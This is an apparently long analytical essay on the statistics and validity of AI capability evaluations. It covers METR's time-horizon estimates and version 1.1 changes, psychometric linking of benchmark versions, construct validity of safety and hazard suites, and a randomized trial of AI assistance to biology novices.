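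METR largely agrees that its figures for individual models are imprecise. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who said the measurement is "extremely noisy". METR computes its uncertainty intervals by repeatedly drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from its data and refitting the curve. The intervals therefore reflect the small number of tasks but not the choice of curve. They often extend by a factor of 2 in each direction.

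The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. Kwa and colleagues point out that if a suite's tasks are unusually easy for their length, every model's horizon will rise, so the errors are strongly correlated between models. For the same reason, two models' intervals can overlap even if one model is clearly better on the tasks they share.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* raises a different problem, the reliability of the task times. HCAST supplies most of METR's tasks longer than a minute. The contributor distrusted the estimated times in particular, because both the contributor and the tester earned more if the tester reported more hours. METR's data listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. But when the contributor repeated the analysis without the tasks with estimated times, the trend barely changed.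 This may have been because the models of 2025 failed most of those tasks, in which case errors in their lengths would matter more now.

The contributor also tried using only fully private HCAST tasks, which left 32 of the 170 tasks. The trend was at first much slower, and the forecast date moved to 2039. METR's researchers replied that the restriction had removed all the short tasks, and also every model from before 2023, because none of those models could pass the remaining tasks. One of the paper's authors calculated that having fewer tasks widened the error bars by a factor of 2.3, and the shorter period widened them by another factor of 3. When the contributor put the short private tasks back, the date moved to mid-2030. The published analysis includes tasks that are less private, but they make it much more precise, which seems a reasonable trade for measuring a trend.

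A more fundamental criticism is that the logistic curve itself creates the exponential trend. One critic estimated horizons from overall pass rates alone, with the same slope for every model, and still got a similar trend. This is less surprising given that, with a shared slope, the estimate depends only on the number of passes.

A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the trend instead arises because the tasks are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' pass rates rise at a roughly steady pace. Suppose tasks are spread evenly on that scale from one second to 16 hours, a range of about 16 doublings, and each model passes every task up to some length and none beyond it. Each increase of about 6 percentage points in the pass rate then doubles the horizon, even without a logistic curve.

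The reply is a convincing defence of the curve, but it also shows that the trend depends on measuring difficulty by the logarithm of human time. If that scale doesn't match difficulty for AI, as Fithian's results suggest, equal steps on METR's chart don't represent equal amounts of progress.

### What METR has changed since March

By May 2026 METR had apparently not adopted any of the alternatives from its March note. Its results page describes a separate logistic curve for each model. The page's update log, whose latest entry is from 8 May, records the 3 March correction and no later change to the statistical method. METR has not explained why it kept separate slopes when a shared slope had predicted better. One reason may be that it considered the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

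METR had also listed some changes that were too complicated for the March note, including letting a task's difficulty for AI differ from its human time. Fithian made this change in October, and his horizons predicted held-out results better than the other horizons he tested. He recommended publishing his horizons alongside plots that show where human time is a poor guide to difficulty.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues has appendices on time horizon diagnostics and on a modelling method abbreviated as MCI, so METR's statistical work has continued. But METR still seems to measure difficulty by human time, according to Newsroom America. The update's much longer tasks may help more than a new equation would, because if the strongest models fail enough of them, the data will show where their curves reach 50%, and the choice of curve will matter less.

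## Linking scores from an old suite to a new one

GPT-5 had a time horizon of 138 minutes on the first version of METR's suite and 214 minutes on version 1.1. A chart that mixed the two versions could show progress where there was none. Evaluators can avoid this by linking the versions, which means finding a rule that converts scores on one into scores on the other. Exam boards have done this for decades because they keep writing new questions.

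Linking two versions requires test-takers or items common to both. When the test-takers are shared, the analyst compares the same people's scores on both versions. People get tired and learn from the first test, so psychometricians usually have half of them take the versions in the opposite order. A language model normally keeps nothing from one run to the next, so evaluators can just run it on the new version, provided the developer still offers it.

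When two versions of an exam share some questions, different people can take each version. If this year's candidates do better than last year's on the shared questions, they are probably more able, and any remaining difference in total scores comes from the other questions. This design works even for AI models that developers have withdrawn, as long as evaluators have kept the old scores.

### A small link worked by hand

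Suppose evaluators fit an item response model to an old cyber suite and later fit another to its replacement, using a newer set of AI models. The suites share four tasks, but the two scales have different zeros and units because each fit sets them based on the AI models it included.

| Shared task | Difficulty on the old scale | Difficulty on the new scale |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1.6 |
| B | 0 | −0.8 |
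| C | 1 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 0.8 |

The tasks haven't changed. They look easier on the new scale because its zero marks the average of a stronger group.

A mean link corrects only the zero. The four difficulties average 0.5 on the old scale and −0.4 on the new one, so the analyst adds 0.9 to every new ability. A linear link also corrects the unit:

$$\theta_{\text{old}} = A\,\theta_{\text{new}} + B, \qquad A = \frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}, \qquad B = \mu_{\text{old}} - A\,\mu_{\text{new}}$$

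Psychometricians call this the mean–sigma method because it uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the shared tasks' difficulties. The old difficulties are 1.25 times as spread out as the new ones, so *A* is 1.25 and *B* is 1. A model with an ability of 1.6 on the new scale gets 2.5 on the old scale under the mean link and 3.0 under the linear link. The linear link is better here because it reproduces all four difficulties exactly. But the model's ability is well above the difficulty of the hardest shared task, so the conversion assumes the same line holds beyond the data.

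A fifth shared task, E, had a difficulty of 3 on the old scale and should have a difficulty of 1.6 on the new one, but someone has posted its solution online, so the estimate is −0.4. Including E raises *A* to 1.77 and *B* to 1.71, and raises the same model's converted ability from 3.0 to 4.5. E is the task furthest from the new line, so an analyst checking for outliers would find it, drop it and recover the original link.

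In *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026) automate this check for Duolingo's English test. They fit a provisional mean–sigma link, discard the 10% of shared items furthest from it, and refit, up to five times. Their method requires the shared items to be stable as a group, but it doesn't require every item to keep its properties, which they consider unrealistic.

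That requirement could easily fail for AI. If solutions to all the shared tasks leak, every task becomes easier and none stands out, so an outlier check would not detect the leak. In the four-task example, a drop of 0.5 in every new difficulty would add about 0.6 to every converted ability, which would look like progress. Keeping the shared tasks private is the obvious protection.

The mean–sigma method also ignores how much a difference in difficulty changes the predicted pass rate. Suppose one fit puts a very hard task at 6 and the other, after conversion, puts it at 8. With a discrimination of 1, a model with an ability of 3 passes the task about 5% of the time by the first estimate and 1% by the second. These predictions are close, but the gap of 2 in difficulty can badly distort the link.

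Characteristic-curve methods compare the predicted chances of passing instead. The version named after the psychometrician Tomokichi Haebara chooses *A* and *B* to minimize

$$\sum_j \int \left[P_j^{\text{old}}(\theta) - P_j^{\text{new}}\!\left(\frac{\theta - B}{A}\right)\right]^2 w(\theta)\, d\theta$$

The sum covers the shared items, and *w* sets how much each level of ability counts. A related method by Stocking and Lord matches the predicted total over all shared items instead of each item separately. Jewsbury and colleagues use Haebara's approach but replace the square with a penalty that grows more slowly for large gaps, so a few odd items have less influence. They also give more weight to items with more responses.

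### Equating and looser kinds of link

Psychometricians reserve the word *equating* for test forms that measure the same construct equally reliably, such as versions of one exam given on different dates. The conversion must work equally well in both directions and for every group of test-takers, in which case a candidate has no reason to prefer one form to the other.

Analysts can still relate scores from tests with different content, as American colleges do when they compare SAT and ACT results. But that relation describes the people who took both tests and may not hold for others. It also doesn't make the tests interchangeable.

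As an AI example, Costa compares six models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The newer test has different questions, more answer options and more demanding reasoning, so he treats the comparison as a stress test rather than equating. He fits a line to the pairs of scores. A slope of 1 would mean moving to the new test shifts every model's score by the same amount.

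| Scale for both scores | Slope |
|---|---|
| Logit (the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer) | 0.98 |
| Probit (a similar scale based on the normal distribution) | 1.04 |
| Raw percentage | 1.31 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.98 |

The slopes differ because the scales stretch different parts of the range. If the new test lowers every model's log-odds by 1, a rise from 80% to 90% on the old test corresponds to a rise from about 60% to 77% on the new one. The gap is unchanged in log-odds but grows from 10 to about 17 percentage points. An analyst therefore has to choose a scale before saying whether a new version stretches the differences between models.

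The logit is a natural choice for percentages, though Costa notes that this doesn't make it the only correct one. The comparison also used only six models, too few to detect a slope that differs from 1 by less than about 25% with reasonable reliability. A slope of 0.98 is therefore weak evidence of a constant shift.

### What changed in Time Horizon 1.1

METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks, added 73 and changed 53 of the 155 it kept. It changed only the definition of 27 tasks, only the human time of 13, and both for the other 13. Models' old scores are still valid on the 102 unchanged tasks and the 13 where only the human time changed. An exam board would treat the other 40 as new questions, because a clearer instruction or a corrected test can change which models pass.

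METR ran models on the new suite and relied on its scale, minutes of human work, to keep the results comparable, instead of using the shared tasks to fit a link. It ran 14 of the 33 models that had horizons from the old suite. It left out the others because developers had withdrawn some, a few needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools, and some had been too far behind the leading models at release to affect the trend.

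METR's table of changes lists both horizons for seven models. The values are in minutes and date from January, before the March correction. The last two columns show confidence intervals.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change | Interval, 1.0 | Interval, 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | 110–1,268 | 170–729 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | 68–281 | 117–480 |
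| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | 48–165 | 74–201 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | 44–144 | 58–170 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | 28–94 | 32–106 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | 4.0–16.1 | 1.6–7.5 |
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | 2.5–10.3 | 1.6–6.9 |

METR points out that the new estimates generally fall within the old intervals. This offers limited reassurance, because the intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, while the two versions share most of their tasks. Despite this overlap, GPT-4 1106 falls outside its old interval.

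The older models' horizons went down and the newer models' went up, so progress looks faster. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. METR describes the change since 2023 as 20% more rapid progress, but a doubling time about 21% shorter means about 26% more doublings in a given period.

The human times could explain part of the rise for strong models. In the old version, people had completed 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more. In the new version, METR had measured times for only 5 of 31 and estimated the rest. If those estimates tend to be too long, every strong model's horizon goes up, and running more models on the suite won't reveal the mistake.

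Over the whole period from 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days. However, METR had no new horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it combined their old horizons with the new series. Joining two versions can create a false trend. It seems defensible here because all the added tasks come from HCAST, whose tasks are mostly too long for these early models. The revision would probably have had little effect on their horizons.

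### Fitting a link to the seven models

These seven pairs are enough for a rough link with shared test-takers. Horizons grow by multiplication, so it makes sense to use their logarithms. A mean link would then multiply every old horizon by 0.96. It would look as if almost nothing had changed, because the strong models' gains cancel out the weak models' losses.

A least-squares line fits much better:

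$$\log_2 H_{1.1} = 1.26\,\log_2 H_{1.0} - 1.53$$

*H* is the horizon in minutes. The line predicts that horizons below about an hour go down on the new version and longer ones go up. If one model's horizon is twice another's on the old version, the predicted ratio on the new version is 2.4. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by the slope of 1.26 therefore gives about 131 days, the same as METR's own figure. The match is partly luck, because METR calculated its two trends from slightly different sets of models.

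GPT-4o provides another test of the line. METR's table of changes omits it, but METR's comparison of evaluation software lists its horizon as 9.2 minutes on the old tasks and 5 minutes on the new ones. The line predicts 5.7 minutes on the new tasks, which is close.

The slope has a 95% interval of 1.08 to 1.45, which would put the doubling time between about 114 and 153 days. The slope depends heavily on the two GPT-4 models. Without them, the slope for the five models of 2025 is 1.03, with an interval from 0.6 to 1.5. Those five horizons rose by 23% on average, with no real sign that longer horizons rose by a larger percentage. The line mostly connects two clusters of models, and there are no models between 8.5 and 56 minutes to test whether it should be straight.

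Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, which is another reason for caution. All the GPT-4 horizons in the table fall within this range, where a small difference in ability corresponds to a large difference in minutes. GPT-4 1106's 57% drop could therefore reflect a minor change in the tasks. The old and new horizons might differ much less on a scale that matched difficulty for AI more closely.

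The link is also poor at converting individual models' horizons. On the old version, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's. The line predicts that this ratio will grow to 2.5, but it shrank to 1.5. Among the 2025 models, the horizons of OpenAI's two rose by 29% and 55%, while those of Anthropic's three rose by between 7% and 18%. Five models are too few to show whether the new tasks favour OpenAI's models, but an exam board that saw this pattern between two groups of candidates would investigate before using the link.

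### Costa's slope and the number of models needed

Costa fitted the same kind of line to seven models and got a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. His preprint doesn't list the seven pairs, but it cites METR's results page as accessed on 12 August 2026, five months after the March correction. That correction generally lowered the 50% horizons of strong models and raised those of weak ones, which would make the slope smaller.

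Lowering the two longest version 1.1 horizons in the January table by 10% and raising the two shortest by 10% reduces the slope from 1.26 to 1.21. Making the same changes to both versions increases it slightly, to 1.27. So Costa probably compared corrected new horizons with uncorrected old ones. If he did, his slope reflects both January's changes and March's change of statistical method, and 1.26 is the better estimate for January alone. The two intervals overlap so much that the difference between the slopes hardly affects the conclusion.

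Costa also calculated how many shared models a reliable link requires. With seven, an analyst has about an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by 25%. Detecting a difference of 10%, enough to change a doubling time of 165 days to 150, would take about 31 models, assuming the same noise and spread of horizons. METR had old horizons for 33 models, so it would have needed to rerun nearly all of them, including some that no longer existed.

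Choosing the shared models well can reduce that number. The slope is easier to estimate when the models range widely in ability, which is why the two GPT-4s provide 63% of the information about it in the January table. But evaluators can't tell from models at the extremes alone whether the relationship is linear, so they also need some models in between, preferably from several developers.

### Separating the software from the tasks

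For version 1.1, METR also replaced Vivaria, the software it had built in 2023 to run its tasks, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. If it had only compared the old tasks in Vivaria with the new tasks in Inspect, nobody could have separated the two effects. So it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems, and three models on the new tasks in both. The resulting horizons, in minutes, were:

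| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | not reported | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | not reported | not reported |

METR concluded that the new tasks and random noise account for most of the changes, and the software for a relatively small share. The results for o3 fit this well. Switching to the new tasks raised its horizon by 23% in Vivaria and by 53% in Inspect. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered it by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones.

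The conclusion is less certain for GPT-4o, whose horizon fell from 9.2 to 5 minutes. On a log scale, the change in software accounts for about 70% of this fall when measured on the old tasks, but only 30% when measured on the new ones. These shares are rough because the figures for the new tasks are rounded to whole minutes, but the change in software may have mattered as much as the change in tasks.

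METR also compared each model's success rates task by task, which is a more sensitive test than comparing horizons because both systems ran the same tasks. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. The other three models showed no significant difference, even though Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 34% longer in Inspect. A large change in a horizon can therefore come from differences in success rates that are small enough to be due to chance.

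Only 3 of the 170 tasks had significantly different success rates in the two systems. Chance alone would normally produce more, although METR notes that its test was conservative. METR examined the outliers and found no systematic problem, so the software probably didn't break particular tasks. More likely, GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the prompts and tools in each system.

The check is incomplete at the low end of the range because METR ran GPT-4-32k-0314 on the new tasks only in Vivaria, before OpenAI withdrew the model. This is presumably the model listed as GPT-4 0314 in the table of changes. If so, Inspect did not contribute to its 35% fall, though it might have contributed to GPT-4 1106's 57% fall.

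### Suites that keep growing

Duolingo revises its English test so often that the test never has a final version. Software writes many of the questions and predicts their difficulty from their content, so Duolingo can add them to the test before many people have answered them. Each quarter, Jewsbury and colleagues have data on tens of thousands of questions and hundreds of thousands of test-takers to analyse.

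The usual method is to refit one statistical model to all the responses, treating a person's answers to questions they never saw as missing. This takes more time and computation as the data accumulate, and can exceed the available memory. Jewsbury and colleagues instead fit a separate model to each quarter's responses and link the results to one reference quarter. They calculate each link 200 times, with different plausible values for the questions' properties, so that the final estimates reflect uncertainty about the link.

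They then combine the quarters, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. Each quarter's fit includes the same assumption about what typical items are like. Combining four quarters would count this assumption four times and make the results look too certain, so they subtract the extra copies so that it counts only once.

Jewsbury and colleagues tested this on four quarters of real data. The estimated item locations, which correspond to difficulty, correlated at 0.998 with those from a single fit to all the data, and the logarithms of the discriminations correlated at 0.991. This shows that the shortcut reproduces the slower method, but not that either is right, because both rely on the same kind of statistical model.

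Developers of AI suites don't need the shortcut yet. METR's two versions contain 243 different tasks, or 283 if the 40 redefined ones count as new, and only a few dozen models have attempted them, so a computer can refit all the results quickly. A joint fit could also include withdrawn models by using their scores on the 115 unchanged tasks. Those tasks would connect the two versions, but the fit would still have to account for the change of software.

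The Duolingo method also assumes that different people take the test in each period. AI evaluators deliberately run the same models on both versions, so combining the versions as if they were independent would overstate the precision.

In a joint fit, every new batch of data can change old scores that readers have already used. Evaluators can prevent this with fixed-parameter calibration, which holds the estimated properties of the old items fixed and estimates only those of the new ones. Old scores then stay the same, but any errors in the old estimates also remain. For example, if a hard task from the old suite leaks, the method will still treat it as hard.

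Costa recommends running a fixed panel of open-weight models on every new version of a suite. Evaluators can keep copies of these models, so developers cannot withdraw them. None of the 35 open-weight models in his data has a METR horizon, although METR's update log shows that it measured several in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. Rerunning these models might add little to a chart of the leading models, but it would make the next link more reliable.

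METR's next suite will probably be harder to link to version 1.1. That version was still current when Costa consulted the results page in August. The nearest thing to a successor is the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, which adds much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America. Weak models will fail nearly all of these, so their scores can't be used to relate the new tasks to the old ones. The strongest models pass most of the old tasks, so their version 1.1 horizons are too unreliable to use for the link.

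Models of intermediate ability, such as Claude Opus 4.6, are the best candidates for the link because they still fail a fair number of the old long tasks and may pass some of the new ones. Developers tend to withdraw models within a few years, so METR should run these on the new tasks while they are still available. Any comparison with version 1.0 would then need two links in a row, and if the second is as uncertain as the first, the combined uncertainty will be about 40% larger than for one link.

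## Construct validity: whether the revised suite still measures the danger

Linking shows how scores on two versions of a suite relate, but both versions may measure something other than the danger the suite is named for. Suppose a suite is meant to measure whether AI can help with a biological attack, but it only measures how many biology facts a model knows. Its makers could correct every item, choose a better curve and link the versions almost perfectly, and the suite would still only test knowledge of biology facts.

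### What it means for a test to be valid

Psychologists faced this problem with traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed judging what a score means by how it should relate to other things. They imagined a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition. If the scores also rise with how tense other people find the students, but are unrelated to social class or career plans, anxiety is the better explanation. Cronbach and Meehl called the system of expected relationships around a construct its nomological network.

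This evidence persuades only people who accept the same network. If one person takes "ability to help with a biological attack" to mean the knowledge a model can state, and another takes it to mean how much more often a novice succeeds with the model's help, the same data may convince only the first.

Forty years later, Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the interpretation of a test's scores, not to the test itself. So a biology quiz could be a valid measure of a model's knowledge of biology but not of how much the model helps a novice. Evaluators who revise the quiz would need new evidence for each interpretation they want to keep.

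In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) offered a simpler account, in which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They thought existing theory paid too much attention to correlation, which can mislead when solutions leak. If the most capable models have also memorized the most solutions, a leaked suite may rank models correctly even though memorization is producing the scores. The causal account also raises the awkward question of whether autonomy is a single attribute.

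AI developers can test causal claims more directly than psychologists can, because they control how a model is trained. Stanford AIMS Lab describes training data and objectives as a way to find out whether a construct really produces the scores. For example, a developer could train two copies of a model, leaving hazardous biology out of one copy's data. If the hazard suite is valid, that copy should score much lower on it, while the two copies should score about the same on general tests. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar case in which pupils are coached for a test. If coaching raises their test scores but doesn't improve their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning.

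### Too narrow and too broad

Messick describes two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out part of the construct. For example, a biology suite might include questions about facts but no requests for help with a failed experiment. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something outside the construct affects the scores. It can make a test too hard for some test-takers, like a science exam written in difficult English, or too easy for others, like a reading test that uses a passage they already know.

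People can disagree about what is irrelevant to a construct. Messick's example is skill at explaining mathematics, which is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but part of the broader "mathematical power" that American teachers wanted to assess. Refusals raise the same problem in a hazard suite. They make the score too low if the suite is meant to measure what a model is able to do, but they belong in the score if it is meant to measure what the released product will do for its users.

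A revision can reduce one of these failures and increase the other. Replacing a quiz with long laboratory-planning tasks would cover more of the construct, but the scores would also start to depend on how well a model uses its tools and keeps track of a long conversation. Stanford AIMS Lab writes the score of model *i* on item *j* as

$$Y_{ij} = \lambda_j\theta_i + \gamma_j N_i + z_{ij}$$

where θ is the construct, *N* is an irrelevant influence such as skill with the tools, and *z* is specific to the item. The weights λ and γ set how strongly the construct and the irrelevant influence affect each item. Adding items averages out *z* but not *N*, because *N* affects many items in the same direction.

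### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Two tests of the same construct should agree, which gives convergent evidence. Tests of different constructs should agree less, which gives discriminant evidence. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several constructs with several methods each, so that researchers could see whether scores follow the construct or the method. These invented correlations show how that would work for biology and cyber suites:

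| Pair of tests | What they share | Scores follow the construct | Scores follow the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology quiz and biology agent tasks | construct | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Biology quiz and cyber quiz | method | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Biology quiz and cyber agent tasks | neither | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the real correlations looked like the last column, replacing the biology quiz with agent tasks would change what the suite measures, even though both versions are about biology.

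Makers of AI benchmarks seldom collect evidence of this kind. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 leading-conference papers that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested. Only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 35% compared the benchmark with others on a similar subject. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate, because when two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The papers date from 2024 or earlier, before most of the agent suites in use today.

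Bean and colleagues advise anyone revising an older benchmark to document the changes, compare results on the two versions and explain how each change improves validity. The explanation is the easiest of these to neglect. METR's account of version 1.1 documents the changes and compares the results thoroughly, but a longer and cleaner set of software tasks is not necessarily a better measure of autonomy.

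Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for convergent and discriminant evidence in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and sorted the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal. They dropped four benchmarks that were saturated and four whose results depended too much on answer format, then compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models.

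Benchmarks of the same safety concept often ranked models quite differently. Some pairs of bias benchmarks and some pairs of refusal benchmarks had near-zero or negative correlations. Among capability benchmarks, by contrast, tests of reasoning correlated with tests of knowledge about as well as with one another, so the scores give little reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as two constructs.

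Refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) were easier to tell apart. As Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found, models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal. This supports test makers' decision to measure over-refusal separately, to catch a failure that refusal benchmarks miss.

Desai and colleagues also found that, among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format (how questions are answered and scored) predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. A multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with refusal tests scored by an AI judge. When they classified formats only by whether an AI judge did the scoring, the effect of concept disappeared. Format and concept probably overlap in this sample, since refusal benchmarks often use AI judges and reasoning benchmarks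 often have exact answers, so I would not rely on the precise ratio. But evaluators who replace exact answers with an AI judge should check whether the rankings change, even if they keep every question.

Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two tests that should agree don't, the correlation can't show whether the fault lies in one test, the other or the construct. Desai and colleagues are similarly careful about the weak agreement among safety benchmarks. Doctors add up five signs to get a newborn's Apgar score, and those signs needn't correlate with one another for the total to be useful. A biological attack requires several different kinds of help, so a good hazard suite might likewise contain parts that correlate weakly. Its makers would then have to justify each part by its role in an attack rather than by its correlation with the other parts.

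### What a factor can show about a hazard suite

Researchers can also use the data to identify possible constructs. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying dimensions that would account for the correlations among many scores. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied it to the 134 models with complete results on their eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' estimated abilities, two explained 69% and three 77%, so a single safety score would hide much of the variation among models.

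| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | language-model judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | a text-similarity measure and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | matching strings of text |

The last column suggests that the factors may also partly reflect scoring methods, as the findings of Desai and colleagues would lead us to expect. AdvBench resembles HarmBench, but it falls in a different group, with the only other benchmark that scores answers by matching text. Rescoring the existing AdvBench answers with a language-model judge would be an easy way to test whether the scoring method explains this grouping.

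*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, analyzes 100 open-weight models across 16 benchmarks and more than 34,000 questions, using a version of item response theory that allows for several abilities. Without information about each benchmark's purpose, the analysis found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety. Most tests of whether a model complies with harmful requests correlated closely with the safety dimension. BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and hardly at all with safety. Desai and colleagues, using different models and a different method, also found that accuracy on BBQ correlates with reasoning, so this result is fairly secure.

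Ai2 scores WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so that a model does better when it lacks the dangerous knowledge or refuses to give it. These scores had a correlation of −0.89 with general reasoning, because models that reason better tend to know more of the dangerous material. Their correlation with safety was 0.21, which was not statistically significant.

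Whether this is a flaw depends on the construct. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a creativity test that correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, at least 16% of the test's reliable variance (0.40 squared) is irrelevant. By the same reasoning, if hazardous knowledge were by definition independent of general ability, at least 79% of the variance in WMDP scores would be irrelevant. But nobody should define it that way, because a model that is good at science in general will usually know more dangerous science, and its general ability doesn't make that knowledge less dangerous. WMDP fits poorly among tests of safe behaviour because it is a capability test.

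The correlation between hazardous skill and general ability matters when evaluators revise a suite. Suppose the two correlate at 0.9 among current models, and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The old suite's score is 0.8 times hazardous skill plus 0.2 times general ability, and a revision accidentally reverses the weights. The old and new scores still correlate at 0.96 across these models, so the results of linking them would look excellent.

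| Model | Hazardous skill | General ability | Old score | Revised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on pathogen research | 2 | −1 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Strong model trained without hazardous material | −1 | 2 | −0.4 | 1.4 |

The revised suite gives the more dangerous model a below-average score and the less dangerous one a score well above average. No analysis of the present models would have given much warning of this, because very few of them combine high skill in one area with low skill in the other. A factor describes how the models in a sample vary together, so it can't show what a hazard suite is for or how the scores will behave once someone builds a different kind of model.

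The factors also depend on the choice of benchmarks and models. Ai2 notes that another mix of tests could produce other dimensions and that its models all date from March 2025 or earlier. Kearns's master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), found that the dominant factor in a large set of benchmark results seemed to be a stand-in for model size. Bigger models do better at almost everything, which is enough to make quite different abilities look like a single ability.

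Shortening a suite makes this problem more serious. Ai2 found that the best 10% of the questions gave nearly the same picture of models' safety and reasoning as the full set. But as with weighting by discrimination, questions that only a specialist model could answer might be cut first.

### Biology: a trial in the laboratory

Since correlations between tests can't settle what a hazard suite measures, evaluators need to compare it with something outside testing. The best public example is a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to carry out tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the Internet, and half could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,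 without the usual safety classifiers. Participants got objectives but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed.

The main outcome was finishing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus that laboratories use to deliver genes.

| Outcome | AI and Internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
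| Succeeded at cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI clearly didn't turn most novices into competent virologists. Smaller effects are harder to rule out because few people in either group finished. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If AI had truly doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference less than half the time. Detecting that difference 80% of the time would take roughly 250 people per group.

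The partial results look better for AI. More people in the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and the group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. The researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, but a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

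Leading models had outperformed experts on benchmarks, but Hong and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between benchmark performance and usefulness in a laboratory. Part of the gap looks like construct underrepresentation. Written tests don't cover manual skill, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But part of the gap came from the models. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and the AI group requested the right materials no more often than the other group. A revised suite could test for such mistakes without a laboratory.

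The trial is less informative about how well benchmark scores predict how much a model helps novices. It compared people with and without AI access, and those with access could switch between models freely. To validate a suite, researchers would need to assign groups to models with different scores and see whether the groups with higher-scoring models got further. The number of steps completed would be a better outcome measure than whether participants finished, since almost everyone would have some progress to compare.

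The models in the trial are also more than a year old, so the result can't show that current models are safe. The participants were mostly undergraduates. If the danger is that AI will help a trained biologist, a trial on novices is the wrong criterion, however many people take part.

### Autonomy: what a time horizon leaves out

No comparable trial exists for METR's time horizon, so the case that it measures autonomy depends on how closely its tasks resemble real work. In a note on the measure's limits, one of the main authors at METR warns that horizons differ between kinds of work by orders of magnitude. They are similar for software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. A horizon of several hours on software tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent can click through ordinary office programs.

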